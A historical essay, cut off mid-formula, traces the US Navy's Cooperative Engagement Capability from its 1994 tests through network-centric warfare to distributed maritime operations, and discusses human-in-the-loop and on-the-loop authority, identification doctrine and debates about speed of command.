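# From Cooperative Engagement to Kill Webs and Joint All-Domain Command and Control

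## Cooperative Engagement in the 1990s

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a US Navy system that shares raw radar measurements between ships and aircraft quickly and accurately enough to guide missiles. A ship with CEC can fire at an aircraft or missile that only another ship's radar is tracking. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) conceived the idea in the early 1970s, according to its own account, *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). The Navy made CEC an acquisition programme in 1992, and in June 1994 a carrier battle group used it to guide missiles against target drones near Puerto Rico.

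American planners have since tried to extend the same separation of sensor and shooter far beyond fleet air defence. Network-centric warfare, the doctrine of the late 1990s, generalised it. Kill webs are networks of many sensors, command posts and weapons that can be combined in different ways to find a target and attack it. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services, and Golden Dome is the planned missile defence of the United States. How much these projects have in common with CEC beyond the general idea depends on who identifies the target, who picks the weapon, who authorises the shot, and how much time and information that person has.

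### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a sequence of actions that ends in an attack. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the two names that the military uses for it, the "detect-to-engage" sequence and the kill chain. (Work is a former US deputy secretary of defense.) For a warship defending itself against aircraft and missiles, the sequence has seven steps:

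1. Detect: a radar picks up an echo that may come from an aircraft or a missile.
2. Track: a computer joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity.
3. Identify: the crew or the computer classifies the object as friendly, neutral or hostile. Some of the evidence comes from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that interrogates an aircraft's transponder and reads the coded reply.
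4. Pair: a person or a program chooses which weapon will engage which target.
5. Authorise: a person approves the shot, or a rule that someone approved earlier permits it.
6. Fire and guide: the ship launches a missile and steers it to the target.
7. Assess: the crew checks whether the missile worked and whether to shoot again.

The sixth step contains three separate jobs. With the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), the Navy's main long-range air defence missile of the period, the ship launches the missile, sends it steering commands in mid-flight, and finally points a radar called an illuminator at the target so that the missile can home on the reflection. All three jobs need fire-control-quality data, which is accurate and recent enough to guide a weapon and not only to warn of a target.

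Before CEC, one ship did those three jobs alone. *Navy Cooperative Engagement Architecture* (about 1991) explains why this was becoming a problem. A working group drawn largely from Navy laboratories wrote it for the Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command (SPAWAR). The group imagined a string of low-flying, hard-to-detect cruise missiles aimed at the most valuable ship in a force. An early-warning aircraft might detect them, but it carries no weapons. A fighter's radar might hold them, or they might cross the edge of another ship's radar coverage, but too briefly for either to shoot. Only the ship under attack has them in view long enough to detect them, lock on and fire, and by then it has time for very few shots. The force has had several chances to detect the missiles but has turned almost none of them into an engagement. The group proposed treating launch, midcourse guidance and terminal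 guidance as separate functions that different ships or aircraft could perform for the same interceptor.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

Much of the sequence from detecting a target to firing on it was automatic before cooperative engagement. Young (1992) wrote in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that once navies had radar-guided anti-aircraft missiles, the process from detection to engagement "could no longer remain under manual control", because only a computer could do the calculations that coordinate radar and missile. Aegis, which entered service on a new class of cruisers in 1983, combined a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically), displays, illuminators, launchers and missiles in one highly automated system.

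A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves that engagement, while one with a human on the loop fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Aegis allowed both. Work lists Aegis and the Army's Patriot among the air defence systems that since the 1980s have had an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, with a crew that can take back control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise says that Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, can each select and engage targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot.

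The crew sets those conditions through doctrine statements, which are rules entered in advance that fix how a combat system classifies or engages tracks that meet given criteria. To give an invented example, a rule might cover any track that gives no IFF reply, flies below 300 metres, travels faster than 250 metres per second and heads for the ship from within 30 kilometres. Calfee (2003), *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, a thesis by a serving Navy lieutenant, lists the kinds of doctrine that Aegis crews used. Identification doctrine classifies tracks by features such as altitude, speed and course, typically to pick out airliners, which fly predictably. IFF doctrine sets which aircraft the ship interrogates automatically. Drop-track doctrine clears false tracks off the screens. Weapons doctrine covers firing, and the crew can set the system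 either to ready the missiles and wait for a watchstander to push the Fire button or to complete the engagement without waiting.

The first setting keeps people in the loop, and the second puts them on the loop. Both are menu options on a single ship, and the difference between them does not depend on networking. Under the second setting, people still make the decision, but they make it earlier and about a class of tracks, possibly hours before any such track exists. When one appears, they can only intervene. US policy has never required either arrangement. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Work stresses that it mandates neither loop.

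### How CEC spread the steps over several ships

With ordinary tactical data links, each ship processed its own radar returns and sent the others only the resulting tracks, which arrived with a delay and had gaps whenever the sending ship's radar lost the target. CEC instead sends the radar's measurements of range, bearing, elevation and, where the radar provides it, Doppler shift. Zinger and Krill (1997), in *Mountain Top*, identify this exchange of unprocessed measurements as the reason CEC can produce fire-control-quality data.

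Cooperative Engagement relied on two pieces of equipment. The Data Distribution System was a radio link with a steerable antenna of about a thousand elements, which formed a narrow beam towards one other ship at a time. Caesium clocks kept all the ships on a common schedule to within microseconds, so that in each fraction of a second pairs of ships pointed their beams at each other, exchanged data and moved on to new partners. If a link failed, every terminal revised its schedule in the same way and routed data around the break. The Cooperative Engagement Processor, a cabinet with 30 commercial microprocessors, aligned the incoming measurements with the ship's own coordinates, which the Navy calls gridlock. It then merged them into one composite track for each object, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, the fiscal year 2003 entry by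 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), explains that each ship ran identical algorithms on the same data and so arrived at essentially the same display. The ships therefore did not need a central computer to hold the master picture.

The whole group thus shared detection and tracking. If jamming blinded one ship's radar, the ship's track continued using measurements from ships at other angles. Cueing also made it faster to acquire targets. When the network was tracking a target that a ship's own radar had missed, and the target met criteria set on that ship, the combat system could automatically point the radar at the target's location. A cued radar could skip the repeated detections normally needed to confirm that an echo is real. With fire-control data from elsewhere in the network, a phased-array radar could acquire the target in a single high-power look.

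An operator on one ship, the net control unit, could enter a shared identification doctrine at a console, and every ship in the network would then apply it. The doctrine used IFF replies, speed, and position relative to borders and airways. In one of the 1994 firing scenarios, it labelled most tracks "unknown assumed friendly". Just after the drone's launch, the ship due to fire used the composite data and the same doctrine to designate the drone "unknown assumed enemy". Sharing the doctrine kept ships from identifying the same aircraft differently, but a mistake in it would affect identification on every ship.

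CEC changed the choice of weapon least. It gave every ship the live status of every engagement in the group, which helped prevent two ships from accidentally firing at the same target. The designers also planned a coordination doctrine under which the network would recommend which unit should fire. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* projected that the 1996 fleet version would make these recommendations, but in 1997 Zinger and Krill still wrote that CEC would make them "in the future". Through the 1990s, then, each ship decided for itself which weapon to fire at which target.

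The sixth step, engagement on remote data, was the new one. A ship could fire and guide a missile using another unit's sensor data, without ever acquiring the target itself. It launched the missile, sent midcourse commands and pointed its illuminator based on the target position from the other unit's radar. Because the illuminator was still on the firing ship and its beam travels in a nearly straight line, the target had to be above that ship's horizon when the missile arrived. Engagement on remote data could therefore overcome jamming, clutter and weak echoes, but hitting a target beyond the horizon required "forward pass", in which a second platform both tracks and illuminates the target. The Navy first demonstrated forward pass in Hawaii in early 1996, using radars and an illuminator on a mountain in place of an aircraft. It intercepted low-flying drones beyond the horizon of the Aegis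 ship that fired.

### The 1994 tests

The test force had five ships with four different types of combat system. USS Anzio and USS Cape St. George were Aegis cruisers. USS Kidd was a destroyer with the older Tartar system, the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower had a third type, and the amphibious assault ship USS Wasp had a fourth. A US Customs Service P-3 patrol aircraft relayed data. In early 1994 the ships worked off Virginia, under one of the busiest air corridors in the country, and checked that each ship built the same picture on its own, sometimes under heavy jamming.

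The firings followed in June at the Atlantic Fleet Weapons Test Facility near Puerto Rico. Drones took off from the island, flew east, then turned back towards the ships. In most runs they dropped to just above the sea, sometimes behind aircraft that jammed the ships' radars. The Navy tried two kinds of cooperative engagement. In the first, remote data cued the fire-control radar of a ship armed with the short-range Sea Sparrow missile. The ship then defended itself with its own radar, but could fire as early as the missile's range allowed. In the second, ships used remote data to engage the drones with the SM-2.

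According to the text of *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, the cruiser Anzio carried out the first engagement in history using remote data, which came from the radar of the cruiser Cape St. George. As soon as Anzio ordered the engagement, Cape St. George's radar began updating its track of the target more often to support it. The caption to the paper's picture of the event reverses the two ships' roles.

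It was an easy shot because the drone flew high. The testers had put the firing ship in a non-reporting mode to force it to rely on the other ship's data. APL reports that in later, harder tests the missiles came within lethal distance of the target in "almost all cases", without giving a count. APL had invented the system and ran the tests, so its claim deserves some caution. The report does establish that the guidance worked more than once against manoeuvring, low-flying and jammed targets.

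Exercises off Virginia immediately afterwards added a ballistic missile target, which nobody fired at. Anzio detected it just after launch, the other ships' radars acquired it within seconds using the shared data, and the ships kept a single shared track until it fell into the sea. The battle group then took CEC to the Mediterranean for the winter, but the system was certified only for testing, so the ships had to switch it off for normal operations.

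The paper discusses operators briefly and favorably. It reports that no ship needed an additional operator because of CEC, and that battle group evaluations showed the automation reduced the existing operators' workload. An operator on one ship started the network by selecting "net start" from a menu. Remote engagement was "essentially transparent" to the operators, meaning that firing on another ship's data looked and felt much like firing on their own ship's data.

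That transparency is good engineering, but it makes the authorising step harder to judge. The paper describes Anzio as ordering the engagement but does not specify whether an officer or a doctrine statement initiated it. CEC's design did not determine this, since the firing ship kept whatever arrangement its crew had chosen. Authority stayed where it had been, but the officer who approved a shot might now be relying on a radar tens of miles away, under another captain. Most operator stations could call up a CEC display of which sensors were contributing to a track, its history and the doctrine in force, though crews might not have time to read it during an attack.

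SPAWAR's working group looked further ahead. It expected a shared real-time picture to make "command by negation" possible across a whole force, with subordinates acting unless the commander objects. This would put a human on the loop at the level of a fleet. The group favoured cooperative engagement, but it also foresaw that authority to commit weapons might spread with the network so far that the task force commander "may not be aware of who is committing weapons". The 1994 system did not go that far, but the concern follows naturally from the design.

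### Time gained and time spent

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why the Navy wanted this. A missile flies just above the sea at 300 metres per second. The ship under attack first detects it at 27 kilometres, which leaves 90 seconds before impact. A remote sensor on the same network detects it when it is still 150 kilometres from the ship, which leaves 500 seconds.

Both distances follow from the geometry of the radar horizon, whose distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. An antenna 18 metres above the water can detect a missile at 5 metres from about 27 kilometres away. The mountain site used in Hawaii in 1996 was 3,800 feet (about 1,160 metres) up, which extends the distance for the same missile to about 150 kilometres, a gap that no improvement to the ship's own radar could close.

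How many shots the crew can take in 90 seconds depends on how long it waits before firing. Suppose that its interceptors fly at 1,000 metres per second, that it needs five seconds to confirm each miss, and that it wants to stop the attacker at least five kilometres away. If it first fires 20 seconds after detection, it can take three shots in succession, but if it spends 40 seconds making sure that the target is hostile, it can take only two.

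With 500 seconds, the crew has about 410 more seconds to identify the track, query it by radio or consult another ship, even if the ship must wait for the target to come over its own horizon before illuminating it. The ship can also launch early so that the interceptor meets the target just as it appears. The Navy has long counted the extra decision time among CEC's merits. *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (2018), a briefing by NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships and combat systems, lists improved decision-making time among the system's benefits, along with earlier tracks that give the combat system longer to react.

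Whether people get to keep that time depends on tactics. Zinger and Krill value the removal of the horizon limit because it allows "time for additional engagements if necessary", but a commander who uses the extra time for more shots has no longer to think about the first one than before. Networking can also shorten the interval directly, because automatic cueing removes the pauses between steps in which an operator might have reconsidered. Some of the new opportunities are also brief, like the cruise missile that crosses the corner of another ship's coverage, and using them requires a fast decision. SPAWAR concluded that complexity and speed together would require "some form of automated decision making", although the commander was to keep extensive control over how much of it to switch on. Networking can therefore either increase or reduce the time people have to decide, and in the 1990s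 it mostly had the potential to increase it.

### What made it work

In September 1996, the cruisers Anzio and Cape St. George finished the last tests of CEC before fleet-wide use. The Virginian-Pilot reported the programme manager's promise that no American warship would again be as vulnerable as the frigate Stark, which lost 37 of its crew to an attack by an Iraqi aircraft in 1987. Integration was slower than this promise suggested. After a full evaluation in 2001, the Pentagon's testers judged the shipboard system effective and suitable, but in fiscal 2003 DOT&E noted that problems remained between CEC and the combat systems connected to it, with no evidence that most would be fixed soon. A year later, it wrote that such problems still prevented operators from getting the full benefit of CEC.

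These were difficulties among ships of one navy, under conditions about as favourable as a sensor network is likely to get:

- CEC belonged to a single service. In the 1994 exercises an Army Patriot unit and a Marine Corps Hawk battery received the CEC picture on separate displays, but neither was integrated with the network.
- Few platforms took part. Five ships and a relay aircraft made up the test force of 1994, and a stress test in February 2001 had 11 participants and 800 to 1,000 tracks. Since each processor handled the data of the entire network, it needed computing capacity comparable to that of a whole battle force's combat systems.
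- The data link was built for this purpose alone. Its narrow beams and high power resisted jamming, and APL put its performance several orders of magnitude above that of ordinary tactical links in nearly every category. The price was weight: the first shipboard sets weighed about 9,000 pounds.
- The engineers knew the errors of every sensor. Gridlock and weighting depend on that knowledge, and even so the designers had to filter out false tracks at rates that a single ship would have tolerated. Grant (2002), in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control*, who had managed the CEC programme at APL, called the use of lower-quality sources and links without corrupting the shared picture a major technical hurdle.
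- The missiles were compatible. An SM-2 accepts midcourse commands and homes on reflected radar energy whichever radar located the target. Ships without Aegis, in the version that the Pentagon tested, could receive cues from the network, while Aegis ships could fire on its data.
- All the targets were of one kind, objects in the air that radar can measure and IFF can interrogate. Even there, the network was much better at saying where something was than what it was. Grant conceded that crews had to infer the identity of many threat aircraft from two facts, that they were not known friends and that they flew suspiciously.

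## How the idea spread beyond fleet air defence, 1998 to 2009

In January 1998, less than four years after the Puerto Rico firings, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute, that the American armed forces should fight as a network. They called this network-centric warfare, in contrast to platform-centric warfare, in which each ship, aircraft or tank relies on its own sensors and weapons. Cebrowski had directed communications and computing for both the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Navy staff, and Garstka was a technical adviser on the Joint Staff. Admiral Jay Johnson, the head of the Navy, had already endorsed the idea in April 1997, when he called the shift from platforms to networks the most important revolution in military affairs in 200 years.

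### Grids, speed and self-synchronisation

A team at APL, which had invented CEC, spent nine months from autumn 1997 working out what the idea meant in practice. *Using the War Room Process To Explore Network-Centric Warfare* (Sinex, Lilly and Harlow, 2000) reproduces a slide that Cebrowski had shown at the Naval War College in June 1997. The slide shows an information grid that supplies communications and computing to everyone. Sensors connected to it form a sensor grid, and weapons connected to it form a shooter grid, also called an engagement grid. In principle, any weapon can then use data from any sensor.

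The slide did not specify whether this meant one network or many. The APL team expected a "network of networks" for at least the next 10 to 20 years, and doubted that commercial technology would suit all of it. When two messages collide on an Ethernet network, for example, the senders wait a random time and try again. A system like CEC cannot work that way because it needs precise control over timing.

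Two further terms described what commanders would do with the grids. According to Sinex and colleagues' summary of the 1998 article, speed of command means turning better information into a competitive advantage by acting fast and precisely enough to close off the enemy's options. Self-synchronisation is the ability of well-informed units to coordinate complex operations from the bottom up, without waiting for detailed orders. Route Fifty's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998) reported that Cebrowski expected forces to become "vastly more decentralized". He and Garstka also argued that reaching the necessary speed would require automating the lower levels of command.

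*Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999), a book from a Pentagon research programme, developed the article into a fuller doctrine. It breaks self-synchronisation into four elements: two or more networked units, a shared picture of the situation, rules describing the desired outcome in various circumstances, and an action by which one unit helps another. For instance, a supply unit that can see tanks running low on fuel might send more fuel before anyone asks. The rules serve much the same purpose as doctrine statements in Aegis, but the units carry them out themselves.

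Part of the book's case for networks is geometric. A ship or aircraft on its own can attack only targets that are both in the area W that its weapons can reach and in the area S where its sensors can locate and identify targets well enough. If n units share fire-control-quality data, each can attack targets anywhere in (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) ∩ W, including those located only by other units' sensors, which is engagement on remote data. This area is never smaller than S ∩ W and may be much larger. The gain depends on identification as much as on range, because fighter crews often detect and track aircraft at distances where they cannot tell friend from foe.

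The book also gives the example of many people scattered around the world, each with a 5 per cent chance of holding the one fact that a plan needs. A planner working alone will usually fail. If the planner can consult n such people, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one has the fact is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which exceeds one half at 14 people and 90 per cent at 45. The book describes the example as over-simplified. It assumes, among other things, that the planner can pick out the right answer from 45 replies and that nobody supplies a convincing wrong one, which is a large assumption when the missing fact is a target's identity.

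### CEC as evidence

Alberts and colleagues use CEC as "proof of the existence" of the benefits they claim. They describe two ways an air defence commander could use it. In the first, the network shows the commander which of the linked ships can engage each incoming target and what weapons they have left. The commander decides when to engage and with what, and so has centralised control over every connected weapon. In the second, for raids that require too many decisions in too little time, software assigns the weapons to the targets.

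The book goes further than CEC's engineers had in print. In 1997 Zinger and Krill still described even recommending which ship should fire as a future capability, so the book was probably describing what the design allowed rather than what crews did at sea. Both arrangements also fit awkwardly with self-synchronisation, because the units don't decide among themselves. The first moves the choice of weapon up from the ship's captain to a commander of the whole force, and the second moves it to a computer program.

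The book relies on other cases for bottom-up coordination, chiefly Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, which the Navy held alongside an exercise in Korea in October 1998. The forces had to stop hundreds of small boats carrying North Korean special forces. Army helicopters, Navy patrol aircraft, Air Force gunships and carrier aircraft shared one picture and coordinated their attacks from the bottom up. The number of boats that got through fell by a factor of ten, and the mission took half as long as it would have with traditional methods. These results suggest the approach was promising, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in war, because the experiment mixed real and simulated forces and the figures come from advocates of the doctrine.

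In an Air Force comparison closer to ordinary operations, F-15C fighters with tactical data links had more than twice the kill ratio of F-15Cs without them. The links showed pilots where friendly and enemy aircraft were, what weapons the friendly aircraft carried and which targets others had already engaged. This helped pilots choose targets and avoid duplicating each other's work. Pilots still decided for themselves whether to fire, and the improvement did not depend on guiding missiles with another aircraft's radar.

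### How far CEC was the template

The clearest support for treating CEC as the origin comes from *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology. The report considers it "probably fair to say" that CEC in air defence first stimulated the broad interest in networked operations. Sinex and colleagues at APL also write that CEC can be viewed as an early version of network-centric warfare. APL invented CEC and so had an interest in saying this, which makes the council's more guarded judgement the better evidence. That judgement credits CEC with stimulating interest in the doctrine, which is a much weaker claim than that CEC supplied its design.

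Much of the design came from business. Washington Technology's *Just-in-Time Warfare* (1997) quotes a Pentagon official who credited Wal-Mart's just-in-time supply system with about half of the company's $3 billion profit in 1996. General Douglas Buchholz, whom Alberts, Garstka and Stein thank for contributing to their book, called the parallels between retailing and warfighting "very, very similar". The book bases network-centric warfare on the experience of organisations, mostly companies, that had adapted successfully to the Information Age.

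The armed forces had also been sharing information long before CEC. Alberts and colleagues themselves cite the Battle of Britain, where the gain came from radar together with the command system the British built around it. The National Research Council notes that the Navy had long used network-like operations to hunt submarines as well as for air defence.

Some examples often used to illustrate the doctrine have nothing to do with fire control. During a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in the mid-1990s, Vice Admiral Clemins and his subordinates used e-mail, shared graphics and video conferences to cut the time they needed to plan the movements of two carrier groups from days to hours. Alberts and colleagues count both this faster planning and the faster engagement of a missile as speed of command.

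The National Research Council distinguished between two kinds of networking. In the first, a fleet commander might depend on sensors and analysts thousands of miles away, "in an Internet-like fashion". In the second, ships within a much smaller region might exchange fire-control-quality data in real time, as with CEC. CEC was a template for the second kind. The first owed more to office computing, and hopes for flatter organisations and bottom-up command rested on it. The consequences of delay also differ, since late radar data can make a missile miss, while a late e-mail delays a plan.

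### Beyond aircraft and missiles

The smallest step beyond the fleet was to bring other services into the same air defence work. In 1994 an Army Patriot unit had received the CEC picture only on a separate display. Wilson later reported in the trade magazine *Military & Aerospace Electronics* that engineers had integrated two sets of CEC equipment into a Patriot command post. The newest Patriot missile could fly beyond the range of the battery's radar, and Navy data would let soldiers use the missile's full range. Another team simulated a link between CEC and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft. In February 2003 Raytheon and Lockheed Martin agreed to pursue a second version of CEC together, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Systems Raytheon Lockheed Martin Team New Block 2 CEC* (2003), which mentions shore-based sites as possible sources of radar data.

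All of this still concerned objects in the air. The goal was a single integrated air picture, in which all units share one track for each aircraft or missile. The U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021) claims that CEC provides such a picture across Navy ships and aircraft and the Marine Corps units that have a version of it. During the 2000s the Navy also adopted FORCEnet, a much wider architecture that joined sensors, computers and weapons across the fleet and included CEC as one component.

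Attacking targets on land was harder, and the National Research Council found naval planning for it far behind air defence. In its committee's example, Marines meet a moving enemy column and call for fire while drones and a radar aircraft track vehicles over the whole area. A person or program must match the Marines' report to one of those tracks and decide that the new target matters more than the one a weapon is already flying towards. The network then sends the weapon new GPS coordinates by satellite every few seconds until it hits. The committee asked how all this could happen within a few seconds but had no ready answer.

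The weapons the Navy was developing fell well short of this. A new guided shell for naval guns would take three to six minutes to reach its target, depending on range, and nobody could correct its course in flight. A truck driving at an assumed 10 metres per second would be 1.8 to 3.6 kilometres from the aim point when the shell landed. An observer ashore was to send the target's coordinates, but the Navy had not chosen the data link. With CEC, by contrast, the missile, the radar and the link already worked together before anyone spread them over several ships.

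Identification changed most. CEC combined radar measurements of objects in the sky. The land-attack scheme needed moving-target radar to detect an object, radar images to help identify it, and intercepted signals for context. In the war over Kosovo in 1999, according to Alberts and colleagues, the crew of a Predator drone operated its camera from one place while analysts at several others interpreted the pictures. The results went to command aircraft and then to the pilots who attacked. The pilot was still the last person who could hold fire, but people far from the target now helped identify it.

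In air combat, pilots held their fire until they were well within their missiles' range, because the rules of engagement required them to identify targets, which they could not do at long range. The National Research Council committee suggested tracking hostile aircraft from take-off and combining those tracks with signals intelligence and airline flight plans. If that worked, commanders could relax the rules and let pilots fire at maximum range. Pilots would gain distance and time but would depend on a chain of inference they could not check by eye.

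A single general-purpose network also could not serve every need. The Pentagon's Global Information Grid was meant to include all the department's communications and computing, including business systems. For the Navy's part of such an infrastructure, the National Research Council warned that some decisions would have to come faster than the network could respond, and that these might need "specialized closed-loop automated systems". Its leading example of a task where a bottleneck could lead to the loss of a ship was missile defence, so the general network might be too slow for the task that had inspired it.

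### The argument about speed

Thomas Barnett, a professor at the Naval War College, was an early critic of the doctrine. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Network-Centric Warfare*, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Barnett (1999) argued that its advocates assumed, without saying so, that people who receive information faster must also act on it faster. He argued instead that "the goal is not to shorten our decision-making loop, but to lengthen it". A force that knows more than its enemy, and knows it sooner, has more time to decide what to do.

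Barnett gave the example of a crisis with a slower opponent. The United States sends a signal, which the opponent misses, partly because American attacks have blinded him. American commanders read his silence as a sign of intent and respond. He is still absorbing the first signal when the third arrives, and the Americans are soon reacting mainly to their own actions.

In their book, Alberts and colleagues responded to the same worry by arguing that networks let commanders move faster when speed is useful without forcing them to when it is not. That is true of the equipment, but it overlooks the pressure on a commander who could fire now and is unsure whether the chance will come again. Garstka had taken a stricter position in his article with Cebrowski a year earlier, which treated automation at the lower levels as a requirement. Alberts and colleagues denied that network-centric warfare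 means "turning the battle over to 'the network'" or even relying more on automated aids, yet they described a CEC that assigns weapons by itself.

Both sides were right about different situations. A sea-skimming missile's arrival time limits how long a ship has to respond, and a ship that spends its extra seconds on deliberation may lose a shot it needs. In Barnett's crisis, the commanders set much of the pace. The doctrine used the phrase "speed of command" for both cases, which made it easy to carry habits from the first into the second. A Navy wargame, Global 98, gave Barnett some support. Sinex and colleagues report that the players, who met at the Naval War College in the summer of 1998, agreed that many decisions about releasing weapons would become automatic. The players were surprised to find that command could also be too fast, because an adversary who felt cornered might turn to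 weapons of mass destruction.

The APL team had asked beforehand who would be responsible if an automated system fired on the wrong target, and how the law would treat it, and had recorded both as open questions. The National Research Council also declined to settle how much authority networked forces should delegate. It suggested that a senior commander might insist on approving an attack on a single aircraft in one peacemaking operation, while a Marine platoon might decide on the spot in another. In a large war, air and missile defences might act automatically for limited periods. A network can support any of these arrangements, just as Aegis could operate with a human in the loop or on the loop.

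Barnett doubted that the shared picture would be either shared or real. He thought senior officers would be tempted to edit it to suit their plans, and to use it to interfere in details that they had previously left to subordinates. CEC was fairly safe from such editing because every ship computed the picture for itself. The wider "common operational picture" was more vulnerable because it was to include predictions of enemy actions, which are matters of opinion. Global 98 concluded that people need not all see the same display as long as the displays draw on common, reliable data. This is only a partial remedy, since it does little to stop senior officers from interfering.

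In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply to the 1998 article, Marine colonel Hammes objected to using studies of companies to show that information systems would dominate war. Alberts and colleagues agreed that "what is good for business is good for DoD" was a dangerous oversimplification, but still wanted to draw hypotheses from business for the armed forces to test.

By 2001 the Pentagon was presenting the hypotheses as a causal chain. According to a summary by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the Pentagon's report to Congress that year stated that networking improves information sharing, sharing improves awareness, awareness allows self-synchronisation and speed of command, and these dramatically increase effectiveness. CEC was strong evidence for the first two links, but only in fleet air defence. The evidence for the later links, which depended on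 how people would behave, was thinner.

In a talk that the Heritage Foundation published as *Planning a Revolution*, Cebrowski, by then the Pentagon's director of force transformation, said that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had shown "the adoption of Network Centric Warfare". Another AFCEA article argued that the lessons of Iraq did not answer Barnett's questions well, including how the doctrine would fare against an opponent of nearly equal strength. Advocates' claims nevertheless grew stronger. Armed Forces Journal's *The NCW illusion* (2007) describes enthusiasts who believed that commanders could calculate exactly how much force they needed and do without reserves, although the 1999 book had said that fog and friction would always be part of war.

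The doctrine also shaped what the services bought. About a decade later, World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* listed the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship and DDG-1000 destroyer, and the Army's Future Combat Systems, among the programmes associated with it. Barnett had foreseen a problem in 1999. He argued that a network survives losses only if it has many members and can spare some, but the Navy kept trading ship numbers for more advanced technology. Presidents might be unwilling to risk a fleet of a few very expensive ships, however well connected.

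## The Navy's distributed fleet, 2010 to 2026

While network-centric warfare spread through the other services as a doctrine, Navy engineers kept extending CEC. Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air (NIFC-CA) began in January 1996 to stop cruise missiles that approach over land, where hills and the Earth's curvature hide them from ships. In 2002 the Navy widened the project to cover fighters and anti-ship missiles beyond the horizon. *Naval Integrated Fire Control* (2013), an account of the engineering, describes the task as distributing the kill chain, which Aegis ran as one self-contained system, across several independent systems. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft tracks the target, CEC carries the data to a ship, and the ship fires a Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) and controls it for most of its flight. The SM-6 can find the target in the last seconds with its own radar, so a ship can hit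 targets below its horizon without the second platform that forward pass needed to illuminate them.

NIFC-CA also turned the choice of sensor into a software function. For each target, Aegis specifies how accurate and timely the data must be, and CEC finds one or more remote sensors that can meet that requirement. The process does not depend on Aegis having information about the type of radar, which makes new radars easier to add. On 12 September 2016 a Marine Corps F-35B fighter supplied the data for an SM-6 shot from a land-based replica of a ship's launch system in New Mexico. In NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts First Live Fire NIFC-CA Test with F-35* (2016), the programme manager described the aim as merging anti-ship and anti-air weapons into "a single kill web". Ten days later the cruiser Princeton used a remote airborne sensor to make what NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts Longest Range AAW Intercept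 from USS Princeton* (2016) calls the longest-range air defence interception in Navy history. The launching ship still controlled the engagement. The test was the tenth live-fire success in a row, which is good evidence that the engineering worked on a test range.

### From defending the fleet to attacking ships

The Navy introduced "distributed lethality" in January 2015 in response to weapons and sensors built to keep its ships out of contested waters, as Gonzalez explains in *After Distributed Lethality*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Force Shift* (2015) describes a plan to give individual ships, even amphibious and logistics ships, more offensive power and send them out in dispersed groups to hunt the enemy. Rear Admiral Peter Fanta summarized the idea as "If it floats, it fights." The planners expected neither a larger fleet nor a major increase in funding. A professor quoted in the U.S.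 Naval War College's *'Distributed Lethality' concept gains focus at NWC* considered this a large change because Navy ships had long concentrated on defending themselves and the carrier.

A hunting group needs data on targets beyond the range of its own sensors, but it would prefer not to transmit, because an enemy can locate a ship by its radar and radio signals. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Give commanders authority* describes surface groups that relied heavily on their own sensors and, until recently, had rarely practised long periods of radio silence, because silence made it hard for commanders to control them. The network therefore had to deliver target data to ships that sent little or nothing back. CEC was a poor model because its ships built their shared picture by constantly transmitting to one another.

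Distributed Maritime Operations (DMO), which the Navy adopted in 2018, applies the same thinking to a whole fleet by spreading ships and aircraft widely while concentrating their fire through networks. In its strategy that year, quoted in an Office of Naval Research notice, the Navy promised "accurate, timely, and analyzed information to units, warfighting groups, and fleets" and a "tactical grid" to connect units into groups and groups into fleets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists the main features: dispersed ships that are harder to find but can still support one another, sensors and weapons spread over more platforms, longer-ranged weapons, more uncrewed vessels, and links that survive attack. Spreading the weapons partly addresses Barnett's 1999 complaint about a fleet of a few expensive ships, because each ship lost is a smaller share of the force.

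DMO is vaguer than CEC ever was. Filipoff (2024) found in *Distributed Maritime Operations*, an Atlantic Council paper, that people across the Navy interpreted DMO in widely different ways and that it lacked the focus to guide the service's development. Part of the problem was that American surface ships and submarines carried only a few short-range Harpoon missiles for use against other ships, and were waiting for an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk.

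Striking a ship is also harder for a network to support than intercepting a missile. An incoming missile flies towards the defenders' sensors, and its speed and course help identify it. An enemy warship can stay hundreds of kilometres away, transmit nothing and move among merchant ships. The shooter may have to rely on a satellite picture or an aircraft's report that is minutes or hours old, and its missile then takes a long time to arrive.

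An example with invented numbers gives an idea of the scale. A warship steams at 15 metres per second, about 30 knots. The last report of its position is 30 minutes old when an American ship fires from 500 kilometres away, and the missile, flying at 250 metres per second, needs another 33 minutes. On arrival the target may be anywhere within a radius of

R = v × (a + f)

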